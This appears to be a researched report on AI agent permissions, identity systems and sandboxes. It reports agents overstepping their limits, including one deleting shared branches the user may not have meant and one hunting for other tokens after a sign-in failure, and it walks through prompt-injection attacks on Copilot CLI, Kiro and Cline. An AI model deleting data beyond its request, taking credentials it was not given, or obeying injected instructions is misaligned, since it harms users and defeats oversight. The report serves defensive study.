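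Copilot CLI has an autopilot mode that carries out steps without waiting for user input. Organizations can configure Copilot to ignore sensitive files, but the software company SparkFabrik warns in its staff playbook that this setting does not apply to Copilot CLI.

### The Nx malware

In August 2025, attackers used coding agents without having to hijack them. Developers install Nx, a set of free tools for building software, about six million times a week from npm, the public library of JavaScript packages. According to *S1ngularity*, Nx's own account of the incident (Strumpflohner, 2025), attackers published malicious versions that stayed online for four hours. Installing one ran a script under the developer's account. The script collected environment variables and the developer's GitHub and npm tokens. It also looked for the coding agents Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Amazon Q, and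 told any it found to list files that might contain secrets.

The script could start the agents and give them instructions as the user would, so the attackers didn't have to hide this request in a document. They had gained the ability to publish Nx packages by opening a pull request, which outsiders could do. An automated job on the Nx repository ran commands hidden in the pull request's title, and the job's token could write to the repository.

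The agents could reach everything the developer could, but they gave the attackers no extra access because the script could too. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, a study by the cloud security company Wiz, suggests that the attackers wanted a flexible search that might escape detection. The search worked poorly. Only about half of the victims had at least one of the agents installed. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests it received, and default limits that confined Gemini to the project folder stopped almost a quarter of its runs. Some Claude runs failed because the option to skip approval prompts itself required approval. The agents helped leak over 20,000 files from 225 users in Wiz's sample, but the files contained fewer than 100 different working secrets.

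The script did far more damage with the tokens it took directly. More than 1,700 users had secrets leaked, and the attackers later used stolen GitHub tokens to make over 6,700 private repositories public. Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub removed the repositories that contained them.

The script sent the stolen data out through the victim's own GitHub command-line program, using it to create a public repository and upload the data there. According to Wiz, the script sent data only if it could use the program this way. A developer who installed the package in an isolated environment with no GitHub sign-in would therefore have kept their secrets, although the script would still have run.

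A narrower permission could also have protected every user at once. The automated job at Nx only had to check a title, but its token had write access because the repository still used an old GitHub default. GitHub made read-only the default for new repositories in February 2023 but left existing ones unchanged. With a read-only token, the attackers could not have created the branch they used to steal Nx's publishing token.

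### A web page and a production password file

In the October 2026 attack on Copilot CLI, researchers at the security company Adversa AI asked the agent to read a web page while it was in autopilot mode. The page contained hidden instructions, which the agent followed. The attack required no malware. Heaton reports that the contents of a file called .env.prod arrived on the researchers' server 28 seconds later, and that nothing on the screen showed that a file had left. Many projects keep production passwords in a file with this name.

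Anyone who can publish a web page could try this attack, but a developer has to ask the agent to read the page. The agent could open the password file because the developer could, and it sent the contents out over the laptop's internet connection. The result depended on the language model, with one carrying out the attack in half of the attempts and two others refusing. Copilot CLI can select a model automatically, and the user then doesn't see which one is in use.

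GitHub declined to treat the report as a vulnerability. According to Heaton, GitHub's position is that the user chose to point the agent at untrusted content. No permission check failed. But coding agents routinely read unfamiliar documentation, bug reports and packages, and a user who leaves model selection on automatic cannot tell how risky a given page is. GitHub's answer also leaves the user responsible for restricting what the agent can reach.

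Blocking access to .env.prod would have stopped this leak, and most coding tasks don't require production passwords. Limiting the agent to approved websites is less certain to work. If the developer approves the attacker's site so that the agent can read the page, the agent can also send data to that site.

### A settings file that runs commands

Kiro is a code editor with a built-in agent, made by Amazon's cloud division, AWS. A flaw in versions before 0.11 could turn permission to edit a project into permission to run any program. Editors of this type can keep a list of tasks in the project folder, and some tasks start automatically when a developer opens the folder. AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) explains that Kiro's file-writing tool did not adequately restrict changes to files that hold such tasks.

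An attacker with no account could exploit the flaw by getting the agent to read crafted instructions. The agent would write a task containing the attacker's commands into the project, and the next time the developer opened the folder, the editor would run them with the developer's permissions. The security company SentinelOne lists source code, credentials and cloud tokens among the things exposed, and the commands could send these out over the network. SentinelOne knew of no verified public exploit code.

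The agent needed to edit source code, but no limit stopped it from also changing files that tell the editor what to run, which it rarely needs to do. AWS fixed the flaw in version 0.11 and offered no workaround for older versions. Reviewing the agent's changes before publishing them is not a reliable safeguard, because opening the folder might run the task first.

Attackers also use such files to stay on a computer they have already infected. Heaton describes a worm in more than 400 npm packages that runs again whenever a developer opens a project or starts an AI coding session. The settings can spread to colleagues who download the project, so he recommends reviewing settings changes as carefully as code changes.

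### Old branches, deleted by mistake

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an accident from the company's internal incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a project and can exist on the developer's computer, a shared server, or both. The agent listed the branches on the server, picked those whose names matched a pattern, and deleted them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

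The agent could do this damage because the developer's saved sign-in to the server allowed deletion as well as ordinary updates. The agent read nothing written by an outsider, and no data left the company. A narrower token might not have helped, because services such as GitHub generally let anyone who can update branches delete them too. The repository owner can set a rule on the server that forbids deleting shared branches. If someone has a local copy of a deleted branch, they can often restore it.

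Inherited credentials matter even when the agent begins with the right one. In another example adapted from the log, a service rejected the agent's sign-in partway through a task. Instead of asking the user, the agent searched environment variables and configuration files for other tokens that might work. Giving the agent a carefully limited token would have offered little protection if it could also read a broader one.

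### Add-on skills

Users can extend a coding agent with skills, which are packages containing a short description, written instructions and sometimes scripts. The agent reads the descriptions to find a skill that suits the request, loads its instructions into the model's context and runs any scripts. Because the agent starts these scripts, they normally inherit the developer's user ID too, so a skill that makes charts gets the same access as one that manages servers.

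*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real skill called "deep-work" that records and charts periods of concentrated work. If a user asks for the last seven days, the skill only needs to read local records. But its instructions also tell the agent to send the report to someone on Telegram, and to collect network settings and the user's command history to send out.

SkillScope is a program that looks for such surplus actions. It judges each action against a particular request, because sending a report is appropriate when the user has asked for that and inappropriate otherwise. For an action a and a user's prompt p, the rule is:

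a is over-privileged if p does not authorize a, or if the task in p can be completed without a

For the second test, SkillScope reruns the skill without the action and checks whether the result still meets the user's goal. It generates the test requests from a map of what the skill's instructions and code can do.

Wu and colleagues collected skills from public marketplaces and kept 68,312 after removing duplicates and unusable packages. SkillScope found over-privileged behavior in 6,590 of them (9.6%). These skills are not necessarily malicious, since a careless developer can also include an unnecessary step.

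The true share may be lower. On a test set of 100 over-privileged and 100 benign skills, SkillScope's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 94.53%. That score is consistent with 95 correct detections and 6 false alarms. If the same error rates applied to the marketplaces, where benign skills are much more common, about 4% of skills would actually be over-privileged, and false alarms would make up more than half of the 6,590. Six false alarms are too few for a precise correction, but the total is sensitive to even a small error rate.

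SkillScope can also rewrite a skill so that a surplus action runs only when the request calls for it. In tests, this cut the number of over-privileged actions that ran by 88.56%, and the skills still completed every legitimate task. Rewriting changes the skill's behavior but not the agent's access, so an attacker who hijacks the agent through text on a web page can still reach everything the developer can.

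### Approval prompts

An approval prompt shows the user a proposed command and waits for an answer. A user who read the branch deletion command carefully could have refused it. Anthropic warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The figure of 93% approved prompts that Parkinson and colleagues cite comes from Anthropic, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%.

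To measure how often people approve a harmful command, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in a test environment and had little to lose, so people may be more careful with their own projects. Anthropic also used the study to justify replacing the permission prompts. However, Anthropic's usage data suggest that real users pay little attention to individual commands. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval but only 3% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts turned off.

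The replacement, auto mode, uses a second model to decide whether to block a command. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the study (89%). The testers caught only six of the commands it missed, so requiring both checks would have raised the total to 943.

This classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the files or web pages the agent has read, so an attacker's text on a web page can't influence it directly. It is weaker at judging what the user agreed to. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, the classifier let 17% through. In those cases, it usually recognized the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. For important changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions.

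Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. The models' own resistance explains most of this result, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks turned off. Protection made a bigger difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.83% when an automatic reviewer handled approvals.

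A hijacked agent in auto mode can still read the developer's files and edit files inside the project folder, because neither action goes through the classifier. To send a secret out, the attacker needs only one command that the classifier wrongly allows, or that an inattentive user approves when prompts are on.

### File and network sandboxes

In a sandbox, the user or an administrator sets limits in advance and the operating system blocks whatever falls outside them, so protection doesn't depend on anyone reading each command. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox lets shell commands change files in the current folder but not elsewhere. The limits also apply to any program those commands start, so the agent can't escape them by writing a script and running it.

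A proxy outside the sandbox checks the name of the server that a command tries to contact, but does not inspect the encrypted traffic. If the user approves github.com for downloading code, the agent may also be able to upload private files there. The sandbox also wouldn't prevent the branch deletion if it allowed connections to the server and the agent could use the developer's sign-in.

Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only part of the session. Anthropic notes that its file tools, MCP servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) still run directly on the computer. Running the whole program inside a container, an isolated environment with its own files, puts them behind the same boundary. According to Anthropic, Claude may also ask to retry a failed command outside the sandbox. The user then sees another approval prompt, and if they approve it, the command runs without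 the sandbox's protection.

OpenAI separates the sandbox, which limits what Codex can do, from the approval policy, which determines when Codex must ask for permission. Users can also block Codex from reading particular files, which OpenAI recommends for local secrets. Such a rule would have kept the production passwords from Copilot CLI's attacker. Internally, OpenAI requires Codex to stay in the sandbox and get approval before contacting an unfamiliar domain.

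The folder where the session starts also matters. SparkFabrik tells its developers to start agents in the project folder, not in the home directory, where unrelated repositories and credentials would be nearby.

Published measurements of sandboxes mostly concern convenience. TrueFoundry, which sells infrastructure for running AI, reports that permission prompts fell by 84% in Anthropic's internal testing. Developers who see fewer prompts might read them more carefully, but the figure doesn't show that they do. The Nx incident offers a little evidence about safety, because folder limits stopped almost a quarter of Gemini's searches even though the malware had turned off Gemini's approval prompts.

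Sandboxes take work to maintain, since each new tool or server the agent needs may require another exception. Even in a well-configured sandbox, a hijacked agent can read any file that isn't blocked and send it to any approved server. It can also damage the project or add harmful code that the developer later runs outside the sandbox, as in the Kiro attack.

### Credentials outside the sandbox

An agent can use a credential without having a copy of it. Infisical Agent Vault, a tool described in *Codex CLI Secrets Defence* (2026), does this with a proxy between the agent and the internet. The agent sends a request to a service such as GitHub without a token. The proxy looks up the right credential, adds it to the request, sends it on, and returns only the service's reply to the agent.

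Malware like the Nx script, running in the same sandbox, would find no GitHub token to copy. A stolen token can keep working long after the session ends, as most of those leaked in the Nx attack did. The arrangement also protects against an agent that searches configuration files for a more powerful credential, if the developer has moved every credential out of the agent's reach. Moving passwords from a file to environment variables is weaker, since any command that receives those variables can read them.

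A hijacked agent can still use the credential while the session lasts. If the proxy adds a token that can delete branches, the agent can delete them without knowing the token. It could also create a public repository and upload the project's code, much as the Nx malware did. To prevent this, the proxy has to refuse these operations or use a token that doesn't permit them.

### A separate machine

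The strongest separation is to run the agent on a computer that doesn't hold the developer's files, keys or saved sign-ins. Someone who hijacks the agent then can't reach the developer's other projects or home directory. Codex's cloud version runs in containers that OpenAI manages and says cannot access the user's own computer or unrelated data. Before the agent starts work, a setup phase can use the network to install the software the project needs.

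The attacker can still read or change whatever the user has sent to that machine, and can leak it if the machine has open network access. The agent's changes must also be sent back to the developer. If the developer accepts a change that contains harmful code and runs it on a laptop, that code has the developer's full access.

Connecting the machine to a company's private network can undo much of the separation. Heaton cites Tailscale, whose software links computers into such networks. When Tailscale connected the cloud version of Codex to a Tailscale network, the agent could reach nearly everything on it by default. Tailscale advises customers to give the agent its own identity on the network, so that it follows rules written for it and doesn't inherit the access of whoever created its connection key.

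## Giving the assistant its own account: Microsoft Entra, Google Vertex AI and public-facing bots

Tailscale's advice to give a coding agent its own identity applies beyond private networks. With a separate account, an assistant doesn't inherit permissions meant for a person or another program. However, the account can have more permissions than the people who talk to the assistant. If nothing compares the two, those people can use the assistant to do things they aren't allowed to do themselves.

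### How an agent identity works in Microsoft Entra

Many organizations keep their employees' accounts in Microsoft Entra, a directory service that controls what each account can open. Entra's Agent ID platform, which creates accounts for AI agents, became generally available in April 2026, according to Devicebase's *General Availability* (2026). Microsoft describes an agent identity as a special service principal, the type of account Entra gives to ordinary programs.

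An agent identity has no password or key. Administrators create agents from a template called a blueprint, which holds the credentials. In Microsoft's example, a company deploys a separate "Sales Assistant Agent" for each of North America, South America, large companies, smaller businesses and startups. The five agents share a blueprint but have separate accounts, so an administrator can give them different permissions. When one of them needs to open a file, the service that runs it uses the blueprint's credentials to request an access token for that agent.

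Every new agent must have a sponsor, a person or group that answers for its purpose and decides whether the company still needs it. The owner, who handles the technical settings, is a separate role that Microsoft makes optional. If a sponsor leaves the organization, Entra passes the sponsorship to the sponsor's manager.

Administrators can grant permissions to an agent directly or in an access package, a bundle of permissions that can expire. Microsoft notifies the sponsor as the expiry date approaches, and extending the access requires a new approval. In November 2026, Microsoft (2026) released a preview that extends its tool for temporary privileged roles to agents.

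An agent can also inherit scopes from its blueprint. The administrator can list the inherited scopes one by one or let agents inherit everything. If agents inherit everything, any scope someone later adds to the sales blueprint reaches all five agents, so Microsoft recommends starting with a short list. The agents also share the blueprint's credentials. Compass Security, which analyzed the design independently, warns that anyone who steals those credentials may be able to affect every agent made from the blueprint.

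To revoke access, an administrator can disable one agent, a whole blueprint or every agent in the organization. Microsoft cautions that the last option may push teams back to ordinary program accounts, which are harder to monitor. Disabling an agent stops Entra from issuing new tokens to it, but a token it already holds may keep working until it expires, because many services accept tokens without rechecking them with the issuer. Short token lifetimes reduce this delay.

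Even when an agent has its own account, its actions can be hard to identify in the logs. Entra's sign-in logs have a filter for agents, but Microsoft acknowledges that its audit logs don't distinguish agents from other identities by default. The audit logs show an agent's actions as a program's, or as a person's if the agent used a user account, which some older systems require. An investigator has to look up the account's ID to find out whether the account belongs to an agent.

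### Microsoft's guidance and Okta's objection

In July 2026 Microsoft published guidance that recommends a dedicated account for every agent. It describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because the job seems to require only reading. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, so they add write access without redesigning the role, and nobody removes the extra permissions.

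Microsoft advises against reusing a service account. It recommends that teams write down the agent's purpose, name an owner and build roles around small tasks, such as "Create a draft ticket". Reading and writing should use different roles or tools. The account can last for years, but additional privileges should expire when the task that needs them ends. Each service should check permissions on every call rather than assume that an earlier program has done so.

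Much of Microsoft's case concerns accountability. After an accident, a company may know which tool an agent called but not who authorized the call or under which role. Microsoft therefore wants logs to record the agent, its role, the resource and any user it acted for. It supports this advice with plausible scenarios but no data on how much the advice reduces harm.

Okta, which sells identity management software, appears to disagree in *AI agents are not service accounts* (2026), published in June, a month before Microsoft's guidance. One of Okta's reasons is prompt injection, which a service account running fixed code doesn't face. An agent also usually works at someone's request, and a log entry that names only the agent leaves that person out. Okta wants to treat the human and the agent as a pair, with both identities in every access record.

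Okta built a demonstration in which a security analyst asked an agent to investigate a server in the company's lab. The agent had no standing access. After the analyst signed in, the agent obtained a token that named them both. Okta's software checked the token against a policy, then created a certificate and a temporary account on the server for that session only. Getting from the analyst's browser to a working connection took 37 seconds.

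The server also limited which commands the agent could run. In testing, the model reliably refused to read the file that holds hashed passwords. But after a few attempts, it agreed to analyze a running program's memory map, which sounds like a normal part of an investigation. The server blocked the command. This was a single demonstration by the company that sells the software.

Okta and Microsoft both reject shared credentials and want narrow roles, temporary privileges and limits outside the model. They differ on whether every access must be tied to a person. The token in Okta's demonstration could not exist unless the analyst was present. Microsoft supports that arrangement but also lets an agent work alone under its own permissions.

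Okta has the better design for an assistant that answers employees, because a system that identifies both the employee and the assistant can compare their access rights. But Okta's example doesn't cover a job that runs overnight with no user involved. That job needs Microsoft's broader model, though this model also makes it easy for a company to let an agent work alone when a user could have been part of the request.

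Okta also argues that companies should get their sign-in system and their privileged access system from the same platform, so that the human's identity doesn't get lost between them. Okta sells both, so it has a commercial interest in this argument. A single platform also doesn't guarantee clear records, since Microsoft's customers have to combine two Microsoft logs to identify some agent activity.

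Microsoft has a commercial interest as well. Microsoft (2026) reports that organizations have registered more than 50 million agents in its management product, Agent 365, since May. Neither company has much reason to mention a cheaper option. An ordinary service account that only one agent uses, with narrow roles and a regularly replaced key, would provide much of the same protection, although it would not record who made each request.

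### Instagram accounts handed to strangers

In March 2026 Meta launched an AI support assistant that could help people locked out of Instagram. Two months later, hackers were using it to take over other people's accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that they asked the assistant to link a target's account to a new email address, and that it sent that address a code that let them reset the password. They briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and the chief master sergeant of the US Space Force.

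Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, confirms the attack. Meta writes that the support tool "worked properly" and blames separate code that failed to check that the email address belonged to the account. Meta's filing in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) puts the number of people affected at 20,225. It dates the breach to April 17 and its discovery to May 31, more than six weeks later. According to Meta's letter, the count may include some accounts that their real owners had recovered, so the true number of victims may be lower.

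Anyone who claimed to be locked out could message this assistant, so the attackers could request a password reset directly and didn't need to hide instructions in a document. The assistant could start a reset for accounts that the person asking had no right to enter. The reset message went to an address the attacker controlled and gave them access to the account's private messages and linked services. Two-factor authentication kept the attackers out of accounts that used it.

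Meta's distinction between the tool and the separate code matters for fixing the bug but makes little difference to the permission problem. Whichever component should have made the check, the system was a confused deputy because it could change who controlled an account and did so for people who had not shown that the account was theirs.

A narrower permission would have let the assistant send a reset link only to an address already on the account. The address would come from Meta's records, so nothing in the conversation could change it. Meta planned a check of this kind before relaunching the tool. But people who have lost access to their old email address, who may need help the most, would have to prove their identity another way.

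Meta says it disabled the tool and canceled the outstanding reset links on the day it identified the attack. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026) reports that more users said they had lost their accounts after Meta announced a fix, and that members of the hackers' channels claimed the method still worked. Meta's letter doesn't establish whether those users lost their accounts before or after the tool went offline.

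### Cline's triage bot

Cline is an open-source coding agent with millions of users. In December 2025 its developers added a bot to their GitHub repository that used Claude to read and respond to new issues. Instead of using a developer's account, the bot had a GitHub token that could only read the repository and write to issues, which was about the minimum the job required.

But the bot could also run shell commands, and any GitHub user could trigger it by opening an issue. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), an attacker could put instructions in the issue's title that made the bot run a program. The bot's job shared a cache of reusable files with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. A program running in the bot's job could plant files in the cache, and the publishing job would later run them with access to Cline's publishing tokens.

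These tokens were meant for nightly test versions, but they could also publish the version that ordinary users installed. Adnan Khan, who found the flaw, explains in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026) that two of the marketplaces tie a token to a publisher rather than to one product. On npm, the token covered both versions because they were releases of the same package.

Khan reported the problem on January 1, 2026, and got no answer to several messages. He published his findings on February 9, and Cline removed the bot within half an hour. Cline also tried to revoke the publishing tokens but deleted the wrong npm token. The page it used to check the result showed no active tokens, although the exposed one still worked.

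On February 17 someone used that token to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. It stayed available for about eight hours, and developers downloaded it roughly 4,000 times, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). OpenClaw is legitimate software, and Cline found no malicious code in the package. But an attacker could have used the same token to run any code on those computers.

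LWN's headline is more definite than the evidence. Khan saw signs that someone had tampered with the cache between January 31 and February 3, but he considers the triage bot only the most obvious way in. His tests on a copy of the repository did show that the bot would run an attacker's program.

The bot had much more authority than its token's permissions suggested, because its commands could affect other jobs. Anyone reviewing those permissions would have thought the bot was safe. Cline concluded that giving the bot a shell was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". Without the shell, a hijacked bot could have written foolish replies to issues but could not have run a program that reached the cache. Keeping release jobs away from the shared cache would also have blocked the attack, and Cline has since made that change.

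### Google's default account for agents

Cline's developers had at least chosen a narrow token. A company that runs an agent on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for AI, may not choose its agent's credentials, because Google supplies a default account called a service agent. *Double Agents*, by Unit 42 researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined what this account could do.

The researchers built a malicious agent and deployed it in a controlled environment. One of its tools fetched the service agent's credentials and returned them in the reply. Those credentials let the researchers read every storage bucket (a cloud folder) in the customer's project, regardless of the agent's job, and download private software images belonging to Google. Google told them that other controls prevented the service agent from altering the images Google uses in production.

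The default token also had scopes for Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and customers could not edit them. Despite these excessive scopes, the account couldn't open anyone's mail, because that would have required a separate permission that Google doesn't grant by default.

The findings became public on March 31, 2026. The researchers used their own agent, although OECD's *Google Cloud Vertex AI Agents Exploited Due to Excessive Default Permissions* (2026) could give the impression that they attacked real customers. A real attacker would have to deploy an agent in the victim's project or persuade a developer to install a ready-made one. An attacker might also hijack a legitimate agent through text, but the researchers didn't test whether that would expose the credentials. Palo Alto Networks sells products that look for excess permissions, so it benefits from alarming results, though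 the list of permissions comes from Google's documentation.

Google changed the deployment process and explained the accounts more fully in its documentation. It also recommended "Bring Your Own Service Account", in which the customer replaces the default account with one made for that agent. An agent that answers questions about a product catalog could then be limited to reading the catalog's bucket. Stolen credentials for that account would expose the catalog but not payroll files.

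The customer has to know about this option and set it up. XM Cyber, another security company, found that people with very limited permissions could take over Vertex AI's powerful service agents. Google replied that the services were "working as intended".

### Allowing only what both parties may do

A dedicated account limits what an agent can do for anyone, but it doesn't make the agent treat an intern differently from a manager. To do that, the system can allow an action only if both the agent and the person asking have permission for it. With the footprints from the GitHub example, which are sets of operation and resource pairs, the authority for one request is:

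A(agent) ∩ A(asker)

Copilot already follows this rule when it reads files for a user.

Suppose a company's support assistant can read tickets, reply to them and issue refunds in two queues, technical and billing. An intern can read both queues but reply only to technical tickets. A manager can do everything the assistant can and also delete tickets.

| Who is acting | Technical queue | Billing queue | Pairs |
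|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's own account | Read, reply, refund | Read, reply, refund | 6 |
| Intern | Read, reply | Read | 3 |
| Manager | Read, reply, refund, delete | Read, reply, refund, delete | 8 |
| Assistant, asked by the intern | Read, reply | Read | 3 |
| Assistant, asked by the manager | Read, reply, refund | Read, reply, refund | 6 |

If the system checked only the assistant's account, the intern could use the assistant to issue refunds in both queues and answer billing tickets. The intersection removes those three pairs. It also keeps the assistant from deleting tickets for the manager, because nobody gave the assistant that permission.

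Suppose a customer hides an instruction in a technical ticket telling the assistant to issue a refund. If the intern asks for a summary of the ticket, the system refuses the refund. If the manager asks for the same summary, the refund goes through, because the manager and the assistant are both allowed to issue refunds. As with Alice's delegated token in Microsoft's OneDrive example, both permission checks succeed even though an outsider chose the action.

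To apply the rule, the ticket system has to know who both parties are. Token exchange provides this information by turning the user's token and the agent's into a new one. Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* describes how Entra does it:

1. The manager signs in to the support program, which receives a token addressed to the agent's blueprint and passes it to the agent's service.
2. The service presents the blueprint's own credential to Entra and names the agent it wants to act as. Entra returns a second token for that agent.
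3. The agent sends both tokens to Entra and asks for access to the ticket system.
4. Entra checks that the manager's token is meant for this blueprint and that the agent belongs to it. It then issues a token for the ticket system.

Vasilevitzky and Elkabas decoded a token from this process. The token identified the user as the person with access and the agent as the program acting for them, and it listed a scope that the agent had inherited from its blueprint. Okta's demonstration used RFC 8693, the IETF's standard for token exchange. Entra uses a different type of OAuth request with a similar result.

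RFC 8693, which the IETF published in 2020, distinguishes delegation from impersonation. In delegation, the new token has a field called "act" that names the party doing the work. In impersonation, the token looks like the user's own, so nobody can tell from a log that an agent was involved.

A token that names both the agent and the manager limits access only if the ticket system checks the scope that the agent received and then the manager's own rights. If the ticket system then queries a database through a shared service account, the database receives neither identity.

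### Scheduled jobs, public bots and other exceptions

When an agent prepares a nightly report that no user requested, Entra issues a token for the agent alone. As with other application-only access, Microsoft does not limit this token to any user's permissions, so the agent can use everything the administrator granted it directly. The company's only protection is to keep those permissions few. If the report needs the sales table, the agent's account should be able to read only that table and write to only one folder.

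Entra also supports refresh tokens for background work, so an agent can keep acting for a user who has gone home. This preserves the intersection of permissions but ties the job to the person who set it up. The job may fail when that person leaves the organization, or gain access to more data when they are promoted. The user also isn't there to notice if the agent does something odd.

Anonymous users cause the opposite problem. The Instagram assistant served people who couldn't sign in, so Meta had no verified user whose rights it could compare with the assistant's. Because a stranger has no right to reset anyone's password, a strict intersection of the two sets of rights would have blocked every request, including those from real owners. If Meta had accepted users' claims about who they were, the intersection would have allowed the takeovers.

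A signed-in stranger may also have too few rights for the bot to be useful. Most people who open an issue on a public GitHub project can't label it. A triage bot exists partly to do that for them, so allowing it only the rights that it and the user both have would block this legitimate work as well as shell access.

For bots like these, the designer has to give the assistant a specific power that the person asking lacks and enforce its limits in ordinary code. A triage bot could be allowed to choose one of five labels, but only for the issue that triggered it. The Instagram assistant could be allowed to request a reset link but not to choose where it goes. A hijacked bot could then do only limited harm, such as applying the wrong label or sending an unwanted email to an account's owner.

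Even a correct intersection of permissions covers only the person who asks, not everyone who sees the answer, as with Microsoft's Channel Agent in Teams. In a chain of agents, RFC 8693 can record each agent that passed a request along, but services following it should base access decisions on only the user and the most recent agent, so an earlier agent's narrower permissions don't automatically limit a later one.

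### NIST, OWASP and the IETF

Official work on agent identity was still early in late 2026. NIST followed its February concept paper with a series of blog posts, which don't have the standing of its formal guidelines. In August, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argued that AI agents need a strong identity foundation. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) discussed how to design systems that manage agent identities.

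In September, NIST (2026) released its final guidelines to help organizations protect identity and access tokens from exposure and misuse. Agents use tokens too, and Cline's experience shows how much harm a single exposed token can do. But protecting tokens from theft would not have helped Instagram's users, because the attackers there did not steal a token but asked an assistant that already had access.

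OWASP, a nonprofit best known for its lists of common software security risks, published a Top 10 for agentic applications in December 2025. The third entry is identity and privilege abuse, which covers agents that inherit or pass on more authority than they should. The list helps developers recognize the problem, but it doesn't define a token format or a test for products.

RFC 8693, an IETF standard written before AI agents were common, lets a single token identify both a user and any program acting for them, including an AI agent. It leaves the rules for comparing the two parties' permissions to each service. A draft submitted to the IETF in 2025 would extend OAuth so that a user's consent names the particular agent that will act for them. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it expires after six months unless someone renews it, so a product that follows one is not yet following an IETF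 standard.

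## Permissions set for each task: MiniScope, Progent and PAuth

Token exchange lets a service identify both the user and the agent behind a call, but the service can't tell from those identities what the user asked for. If a clerk and the clerk's AI assistant may both pay any supplier, the intersection of their permissions still covers every supplier, even when the clerk wants to pay only one.

Suppose the clerk types "pay invoice 2207 from Harlow Print". The invoice is in the company's accounting program and lists a bank account and an amount of $480. The assistant has to look up the invoice, then ask the bank for a transfer. But a stranger has added a comment to the invoice telling AI assistants to send $4,800 to another account. Three research designs would give the assistant permissions for this task alone, and they differ in how much of the stranger's instruction the assistant could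 still carry out.

### MiniScope and the cheapest set of scopes

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses the OAuth scopes that services already publish. The documentation lists the methods (operations a program can request) that each scope permits. If one scope permits everything another does and more, MiniScope places the broader scope higher in a hierarchy.

The assistant first submits a plan that lists its intended calls. A solver then looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers them all. It minimizes

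cost(s₁)x₁ + cost(s₂)x₂ + … + cost(sₙ)xₙ

where xᵢ is 1 if the set includes scope sᵢ and 0 if it doesn't, and the cost of a scope is the number of methods it permits. Say the accounting program offers "read invoices" (6 methods) and "manage invoices" (20), while the bank offers "make payments" (5) and "full account access" (30). The cheapest set for the clerk's request is "read invoices" and "make payments", at a cost of 11.

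Choosing scopes is harder in real services because a method can be available through more than one branch of the hierarchy, as 24 of the 37 methods in Google Calendar are. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately may therefore not give the smallest total. The cost formula also counts a method twice if two chosen scopes both permit it. Two overlapping scopes might count as 20 methods but permit only 12 different ones, and the solver would then select a single scope that permits 15. Developers can substitute another cost formula.

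MiniScope shows the user any new scopes, which the user can refuse or allow once, for the session or permanently. The assistant gets a session token and never receives the user's real credentials. MiniScope checks each call against the approved scopes before adding the credentials and passing the call on. This protection assumes that users make sensible decisions and that each service's tools do what their documentation says. It doesn't rely on the model or on anything the tools return. If the stranger's comment made the assistant try to delete the invoice, the clerk would see a request for "manage invoices" and could refuse it.

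MiniScope would still allow the fraudulent payment, because the "make payments" permission covers both $480 to Harlow Print and $4,800 to the stranger. Zhu and colleagues say that MiniScope offers no guarantee against attacks that only change the arguments of a permitted call.

The MiniScope paper tested the system on ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, using requests written by a language model. It measured permissions, delay and prompts, but not attack success. Given the same plans and scope lists, three commercial models from 2025 chose the same scopes as MiniScope's solver 70–83% of the time, compared with 20–34% for two open models. For requests that involved several applications, GPT-5's choices permitted 1.12 times as many methods as the solver's, and Qwen3-30B's permitted 2.19 times as many. MiniScope made the assistant 1–6% slower.

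The solver also found six real connectors for ChatGPT and Claude that requested more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 methods when 32 would have been enough. The extra access included changing and deleting email, although the interface advertised only reading.

### Progent and rules that change during the task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts both the tools an assistant can call and the arguments it can pass to them. A rule might allow a payment only if the recipient is Harlow Print's account and the amount is $480. A program outside the model checks every call against the current rules and blocks any that no rule allows.

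A language model writes the first rules from the user's request. For a request to pay invoice 2207, these rules might allow only the invoice lookup. Once the lookup returns the account and the amount, the model proposes a rule for the payment. A solver, a program that tests logical statements, then compares the new rules with the old ones. If the new rules allow only calls that the old rules already allowed, the update is a narrowing and takes effect at once. Otherwise, it is an expansion and needs approval.

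The payment rule is an expansion, so the clerk would review it if the company has chosen human review. If the stranger's comment led the model to propose the wrong account, the clerk would have a chance to notice. Progent can also refuse all expansions, which would block this payment, or approve them all, which would remove most of the protection. Shi, He and colleagues prove that the set of allowed calls can only shrink unless someone or something approves an increase. The proof doesn't cover whether the approval was wise or whether the first rules were narrow enough.

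The first rules can easily be too wide. If the clerk asks the assistant to pay an invoice but doesn't give an account number, the model might predict that the task requires a payment and allow payments to any account. Sending money to the stranger would then require no expansion of the rules, so nobody would see a prompt.

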